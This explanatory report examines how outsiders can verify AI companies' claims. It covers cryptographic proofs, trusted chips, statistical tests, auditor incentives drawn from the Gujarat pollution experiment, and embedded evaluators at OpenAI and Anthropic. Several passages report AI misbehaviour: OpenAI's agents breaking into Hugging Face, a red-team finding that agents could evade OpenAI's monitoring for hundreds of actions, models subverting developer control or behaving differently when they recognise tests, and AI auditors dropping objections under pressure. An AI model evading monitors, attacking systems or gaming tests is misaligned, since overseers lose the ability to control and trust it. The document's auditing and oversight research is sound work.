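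Sable checks every token of a reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply ends. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore mainly suited to models whose weights are already public. In one test, its whole-number version of the model chose the same most likely token as the original only 86.3% of the time.

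Checking only a random sample of the computation avoids some of these problems. Song's design works with the ordinary rounded arithmetic of a commercial service. If a provider cheats on a share *s* of the work, the chance that *k* random samples all miss it is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 105, a provider making 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a one in a trillion chance of success. But at this setting, a provider could cheat on just under half of the work in every reply and pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

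*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also samples the computation, and checking a proof takes about 12 milliseconds. The proofs reveal the sampled weights, so they expose part of a secret model.

Some speed claims need checking too. *NanoZK* (2026) labels its GPU times as projections from smaller tests on ordinary processors. Attestable reports proving 53 to 77 tokens per second, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that, as of 12 August 2026, the company had published nothing that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks.

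Even FlashProve's checking software requires some trust. Its creators used the proof language Lean to prove that the protocol is secure, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system.

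### Trusting a chip instead

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to run audits between parties that don't trust each other. The developer and the auditor encrypt the model and the test questions, respectively, before sending them to the sealed area, so neither sees the other's secrets. The chip runs the test, then signs a record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, which goes into a public log. When a customer later asks a question, a sealed area loads the model, checks its hash against the log and signs the answer.

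Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary GPU. The paper's summary instead gives 21.7 times, which matches the extra cost of using an ordinary processor without the sealed area. They expect GPUs with sealed areas to reduce the overhead to about five times, which would make this method much cheaper than current zero-knowledge proofs.

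The auditor and the customer still have to trust the chip's maker and its signing keys. In the prototype, the maker was Amazon, so a customer checking an Anthropic model this way would be relying on one of Anthropic's investors. Running the audit on several makers' chips lets customers choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any of the chips could leak the model or the test.

Physical attacks are another weakness. noze reports that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, doesn't cover sophisticated ones. A developer with its own data centre would have plenty of time alone with the chips. According to Song, this kind of protection also doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which are also AI chips.

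### Comparing a live service with a reference copy

A customer can also test a service statistically, without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares the service's replies with those from a reference copy of the model to test whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the real model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute answers "yes" 50% of the time. If the provider always uses the substitute, a tester needs about 220 replies for the gap to reach three standard errors. If the provider uses it for only one reply in ten, the gap shrinks to one percentage point and the tester needs about 22,000 replies.

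*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries existing tests against providers that compress the model, swap it at random or evade benchmarks, and suggests trusted hardware as a way to get stronger guarantees. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider may recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. A detected difference is good evidence that something has changed, but passing a test doesn't prove that every customer gets the right model.

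Private queries could stop a provider from singling out the auditor. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the provider commits to a database of the model's answers, and the auditor then looks up entries without revealing which ones. This could work for a loan model with a limited number of possible inputs, but not for a chatbot, because no provider could list its answers to every possible request.

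Statistical tests also need a reference copy of the model, which is easy to get only if the weights are public. *TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues, describes a method with the same limitation, which takes fingerprints from a model's internal calculations. The provider stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker with the same weights repeats the calculations and compares the results. The method made no mistakes in the paper's tests. If the model is secret, an auditor with access to the weights could run this check, but the hospital could not.

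### From the audit to the hospital

Suppose the developer of model A uses zero-knowledge proofs and agrees to serve the same whole-number version that the auditor tests. A dishonest developer could still mislead the hospital at each of the four steps in this process.

1. The developer publishes the hash of model A in a public log, so it can't give the auditor one hash and the hospital another. The commitment also has to cover the hidden instructions and filters, or the developer could change them later. The log should include every test, so that the developer can't have 20 versions tested and advertise only the best score.

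2. The auditor writes 1,000 questions after the developer has committed, so the developer can't train model A on them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build this order into their method. They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, but they got these figures by adding up timings for separate parts of the calculation on artificial data.

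3. The developer runs the model and proves that each answer came from the committed weights. It can no longer invent answers or substitute another model's. But the model may behave well only because it recognises the test, or it may contain one of the backdoors that full access can't reveal. The proofs would be valid in both cases.

4. The hospital receives 10,000 summaries a month. It picks 60 at random after they arrive and demands proofs for them. At FlashProve's overhead, this uses roughly as much computing as 4,300 ordinary summaries. If the developer used a cheaper model for 5% of the summaries, the hospital has a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer did so for only 0.1%, the chance is 6%. The hospital's contract should treat a missing proof as a failure, because a developer that has cheated may blame a technical fault.

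The proof also leaves out anything that happens outside the model. If model A looks up a drug dose in a database, the hospital can't tell from the proof whether the dose came from there. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider could invent such results, because existing proofs cover only the model's own calculation.

Even if the developer never cheats, the hospital learns only how model A answered the auditor's questions and that the same model is probably writing its summaries. If the auditor asked only about adults, the hospital learns nothing about mistakes in children's records, even from a perfect proof. South and colleagues say that a proof of a score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Secure chips and comparisons with a reference copy have the same limit.

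### Proving that no secret training took place

A developer might claim that it has trained only the models it has disclosed, for example to show that it is obeying a limit on computing power. To support this claim, it would have to prove how it trained those models and account for the rest of its computing.

A proof of training shows that committed weights came from running a stated method on committed data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that could let authors check whether a developer trained on their work, without seeing the training data or the weights. It worked for simple recommendation systems and image classifiers.

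A proof of how a large model was trained has to cover many training steps. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which took 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove, for a model tens of thousands of times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. Liang and colleagues' own method is faster because it tests the finished model, so it can't show how the developer trained it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proving times of two to four minutes for fine-tuning calculations on models with 3 to 13 billion weights.

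*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design that combines proofs of random samples of a training run with observations of the computer network. The design doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

Even a perfect proof of one training run can't rule out another. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days, and proves that it used 500,000 to train model A and 250,000 to serve customers. The other 150,000 may have gone to repairs, idle time and failed experiments, or to a secret training run 30% as large as the disclosed one. To tell which, an overseer needs reliable measurements of what the chips were doing. It also needs a list of every chip the developer can use, including any rented elsewhere.

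The 2020 report on verifiable claims recommended a trial of this kind of accounting in which, according to OpenAI's summary, at least one laboratory would estimate the computing used in a single project in great detail and report what it learned. The methods cannot yet verify a frontier developer's whole operation, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits infeasible for now. An overseer looking for a secret training run would currently learn more from cloud bills and employees than from a cryptographic proof.

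## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

Auditors are more likely to tell the truth if the audited company neither chooses nor pays them, and if someone else repeats part of their work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a package of such changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. AI companies still choose most of their own outside evaluators, and there may be too few qualified evaluators to copy the Gujarat system directly.

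### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, many factories in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

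*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced very unreliable reports. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. An honest auditor also risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

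The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half under a new system and left the rest under the usual one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
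| Who checked the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

The repeat visits, called backchecks, were unannounced. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. They weren't allowed to audit these factories, so they couldn't win clients by being lenient. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned the highest fee, and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

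Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered backchecks of factories under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the usual system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

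Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's usual practice of threatening closure or cutting off the electricity only when a factory exceeded a limit many times over. Accurate audits seem to have changed what factories did only where bad results had serious consequences. The 0.21 estimate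 is sensitive to a few very high readings and shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% are capped, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of it and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on each other. If the fund had raised the fee without backchecks, auditors could have kept the extra money and still invented their readings. With backchecks alone, factories could still have hired the most lenient auditor.

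Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. But the researchers didn't assign accuracy pay at random, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory and brings benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

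### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one agency judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gaps between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both are consistent with payment biasing ratings.

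In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment until it saw a rating it liked, but issuers could still choose the agency.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the SEC had recommended it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the law moved the decision from managers to a committee of the board.

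Inspections appear to have improved audits. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some of whom worked in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report weak financial controls and doubts about a client's survival. But poor audits remained common. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. A poor audit also doesn't mean the accounts were false.

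### Paying auditors for the faults they find

A government could try to motivate AI auditors by paying a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use a mathematical model to argue that this would fail. In their model, a good auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one, who never finds anything. The government can't tell the two apart, but each AI company knows which kind it has before deciding how safely to work.

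A company facing a good auditor works safely if the chance of being caught is high enough. The good auditor then finds no faults, so it earns no bounty and loses 1 unit, while a careless auditor breaks even. Over time auditors learn to be careless, and companies cut corners.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if someone later discovers a fault that the auditor missed. Suppose the payment is 1.2 units. A good auditor's client works safely, so the auditor keeps the payment and makes a profit of 0.2 units. A careless auditor's client cuts corners, and when the government finds out, the auditor has to return the payment and is left with nothing.

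The argument against bounties depends mainly on the assumption that companies can judge an auditor before choosing how to behave. If they can't, some will cut corners even when their auditor is good. For example, if half of companies cut corners and a good auditor catches 60% of those, the auditor will find a fault in 30% of its audits, and a bounty above 3.3 units would cover its extra cost. The assumption is plausible for AI developers, who usually know their evaluators well, but it would be less plausible if an unknown team audited them unannounced.

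Taking payments back has its own weakness, because the government has to discover what the auditor missed. Suppose it discovers a share *q* of missed faults and pays each auditor *g*. Being a good auditor is then more profitable only if

*g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *q*), so *g* > 1/*q*

If only one missed fault in ten comes to light, the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost of a good audit. Dangerous flaws in an AI model may stay hidden for years, so a regulator using this scheme would need backchecks to find them sooner. A bounty pays auditors only for the faults they report, so they earn nothing for correctly finding none and have a reason to exaggerate. Gujarat's bonus rewarded accuracy instead, so an auditor could earn it by correctly reporting that a factory was clean.

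### Who pays AI evaluators now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Some outside evaluators had received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small group of donors, companies and governments.

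METR has raised roughly $71 million in commitments. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which include its review of the Hugging Face attack. But it relies on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged this reliance gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

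Evaluators who avoid company money may come to depend on a few donors instead. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes ties between this funder and Anthropic, but reports finding no evidence that they influenced its grants. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since looked for other donors.

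Auditing may be limited more by a lack of qualified people than by a lack of money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. Many people with the right skills have worked for the companies they would audit. Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind, so a rule against any past connection to those companies would have excluded her.

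AI models could do some of the auditing, but the audited side may be able to persuade them to drop their objections. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 test cases in which one AI model tried to justify a decision that the evidence didn't fully support, and another audited it. In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected, then approved the decision after a reply that contained no new evidence. Telling the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%. In 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision, though if the real rate were 12%, this would still happen by chance about 4% of the time. The experiment is small, but it suggests that an AI auditor shouldn't drop an objection unless it receives new evidence.

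### Designs for AI audits

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay the auditor, and for both to disclose the relationship. This is quick, and the developer has a reason to choose someone who understands its technology. Honest auditors may also profit from their reputation. Even in Gujarat, a companion study found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more. But disclosure doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer, and readers can't calculate how much to discount the report. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew that factories paid their auditors, and the reports were still unreliable.

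Companies may not disclose an auditor's conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, but NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access, so who chooses the auditor matters as well as who pays.

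Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the auditors. They suggest that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and move auditors between companies after a set period. An auditor could then criticise one developer without losing its income.

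If contributions are voluntary, developers could together withhold money from an audit fund that was too strict. A developer with something to hide could also refuse to join. Even in Gujarat, where the law required factories to be audited, about 30% of them filed no audit in a typical year. Developers and philanthropists already pool money in the AI Safety Fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund has over $10 million, but it pays for research rather than for audits of its backers.

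Insurers have a better motive than most auditors to find the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Boilers explode one at a time, and an insurer can learn from each accident. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm many customers at once, and insurers have little record of past disasters to help them set prices.

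Fortune (2026) published an argument that insurers can't yet judge catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessments. If so, insurers need good audits before they can help to create them. Insurers also have too little reason to pay for tests aimed at the worst cases, because policies limit their losses. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one. Insurance therefore looks more useful for common, moderate harms.

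A government could assign auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and charge developers a compulsory fee. Developers could not dismiss a strict auditor or opt out. The main objection is that officials might choose slowly or badly. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that all measured the same pollutants with standard methods, but AI evaluators specialise, and an unskilled one might miss problems and falsely reassure everyone. If only 5 of 40 organisations could run a serious test of an AI system's hacking skills, a random choice among all 40 would pick a suitable one just one time in eight.

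Assigning auditors could also delay releases. Developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, so a government that took a month to assign one would hold up every model, including any that were safer than the ones they replaced. It could avoid most of this delay by picking a team at random from a list of qualified ones before a model is finished. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, which would suit audits of AI companies. With only a few teams on each list, developers could still guess which one they would get, and could try to stay friendly with all of them. Even so, compulsory fees and assignment from such a list come closest to the system that worked in Gujarat.

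Whoever assigns the auditors, an "auditor of auditors" could inspect their work, as the PCAOB does for accounting firms and the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Of these designs, only this one directly tests whether auditors tell the truth. But it needs some of the same scarce experts, who may be friends of the people they are checking. Universities and government institutes that don't sell audits would be the best candidates.

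AI audits would need a different pattern of backchecks from factory audits. An auditor who files false readings for ten factories, each with a 20% chance of a backcheck, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor may do only a few large audits a year, and at the same rate a single false report would go unchecked 80% of the time. Rechecking a small part of every audit would be better. If an auditor misreported 10% of the tasks in a test, a second team that rechecked 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the false results. The second team should re-mark the model's original answers as well as rerun the tasks, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and an honest auditor shouldn't lose its licence because of that variation.

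## What can evaluators working inside AI companies establish?

Evaluators working inside an AI company can establish whether it follows its own safety rules and whether its tests and monitoring work as claimed, provided the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can see evidence that customers and most regulators never get, such as records of past incidents and the decisions that led to a release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators in, but the companies chose the evaluators and kept some control over what the public could read.

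### Four levels of assurance

Each of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues requires more time and access than the one below it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
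| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence, and favourable test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems outside the sampled areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties |
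| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's tests. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample resemble the rest.

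Suppose a company made 100 safety decisions last year and broke its own rules in 10 of them. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 10. If the company leaves the 10 off the list it gives the auditor, the chance falls to zero. An AAL-2 audit can therefore be good evidence that a company wasn't careless, but weak evidence that it didn't commit fraud.

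AAL-3 auditors would have enough access to notice decisions missing from the list. But Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat shouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. They modelled AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties. It would include taking apart sample chips to look for tampering and paying bounties to employees who report hidden computing power.

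In January 2026 they wrote that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have all since agreed to send evaluators into AI companies.

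### Six days, then three weeks, at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack. Goyal and colleagues say this was the only external investigation. The researchers could examine only seven questions that they and OpenAI had agreed on in advance, and they couldn't send requests to the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

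This investigation falls below Brundage and colleagues' criteria for AAL-1, which normally takes weeks and includes access to the model. A short investigation can still reconstruct one event if the records are good, and Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack. But this one can't support a general conclusion about OpenAI's safety practices, because the researchers had no authority to follow leads outside the seven questions.

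*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own agents. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' work the system covered and to find out whether agents could switch it off or get around it. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

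The evaluators found several new weaknesses in the monitoring, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to the broadcaster CNA, the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The exercise was about as long as a typical AAL-1 audit. The evaluators' access to code, documents and staff was closer to AAL-2, though only for one system. The low assurance level matters less here because the result was unfavourable to OpenAI. A company that wanted to deceive its evaluators would have little reason to let them find real holes in its safeguards. If they had found nothing, it could have been because two people could not search the whole system in three weeks or because OpenAI had not shown them all of it.

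The findings were also out of date when the public learned of them. They describe the monitoring system as of 21 July, but the evaluators published their summary on 22 October, and OpenAI had been expanding the system in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. Without a second test, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the system no longer has the serious weaknesses found in July.

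### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun working with "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions). The team can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

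Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details.
- Those in the third tier have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second. METR is the only one so far.

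Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. The first tier does not give evaluators that freedom, because a company that must approve a report can block an unfavorable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

METR's arrangement comes closest to AAL-2, if the team stays for months. It provides the internal documents and contact with staff that AAL-2 requires, and it meets one condition of AAL-3, since METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. But AAL-3 would also require auditors from more than one organisation, with white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything. The ban on seeing architecture could matter too, for example because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in text that a monitor can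 read. SecureBio's review would not reach even AAL-1 unless it also tested the model, because checking a chapter mostly means checking what Anthropic chose to write.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which has a different job.

Apollo Research is a company that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will assess four claims:

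1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to audit than a general promise of safety. The second relies on a test, and a model that recognises it is being tested might behave differently than it otherwise would. The third depends on the fourth, because OpenAI's records won't include attempts that its monitors missed.

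Apollo can study selected models, training data, code and records of suspicious behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. The work is long and deep enough for AAL-2 on these four claims. But it is a weak AAL-2 because OpenAI chooses the models, time periods and employees, and an auditor at that level has to assume the sample is representative.

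METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test versions of the model saved at different stages. This assessment would fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, depending on how long METR has. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which would let METR check the fixes from the summer.

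Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for the nonprofit research lab to examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests can catch deception and cheating. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, so if they use all that time, the report can't appear before mid-January 2027. They will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, some of OpenAI's unpublished tests, and many records of earlier test runs. OpenAI must approve each evaluator. It will cover computing and equipment costs but won't otherwise pay Transluce. The pilot is an AAL-1 assessment with some of the documents an AAL-2 auditor would expect. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

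Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. The work may make models safer, but it doesn't belong on the assurance scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI rather than to help outsiders check whether OpenAI's claims are true.

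### What the evaluators can publish

An evaluator may discover that a claim is false but be unable to show the public why. The published terms differ in what the company can remove from a report and whether the evaluators can object.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | They couldn't disclose redactions on their own |
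| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether they think each redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

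METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest because the company can't veto the report and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. They are much better than the terms METR accepted at OpenAI in the summer, when the exercise produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a blog post for the public.

Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and if Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. That helps if the committee acts on them, but outsiders couldn't know what the committee had read.

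Apollo has agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps gossip out of the report, and a formal confirmation puts the company on record. But the rule also gives OpenAI influence over the evidence most likely to embarrass the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

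The right to describe what is missing is valuable even when the evidence stays secret. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked OpenAI for and whether OpenAI agreed. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and a list like this lets readers do the same.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

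Anthropic had largely kept its promise by mid-October, though with only one evaluator and with exceptions for customers' data, legal advice and architecture. Reuters reported that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

OpenAI had not kept its promise by the end of November. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

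OpenAI describes the agreements differently. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says evaluators will get "deep access" to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and that this is only a first phase. It presents the work as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting the accord. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and he reads this as a sign that the company is backing away from it.

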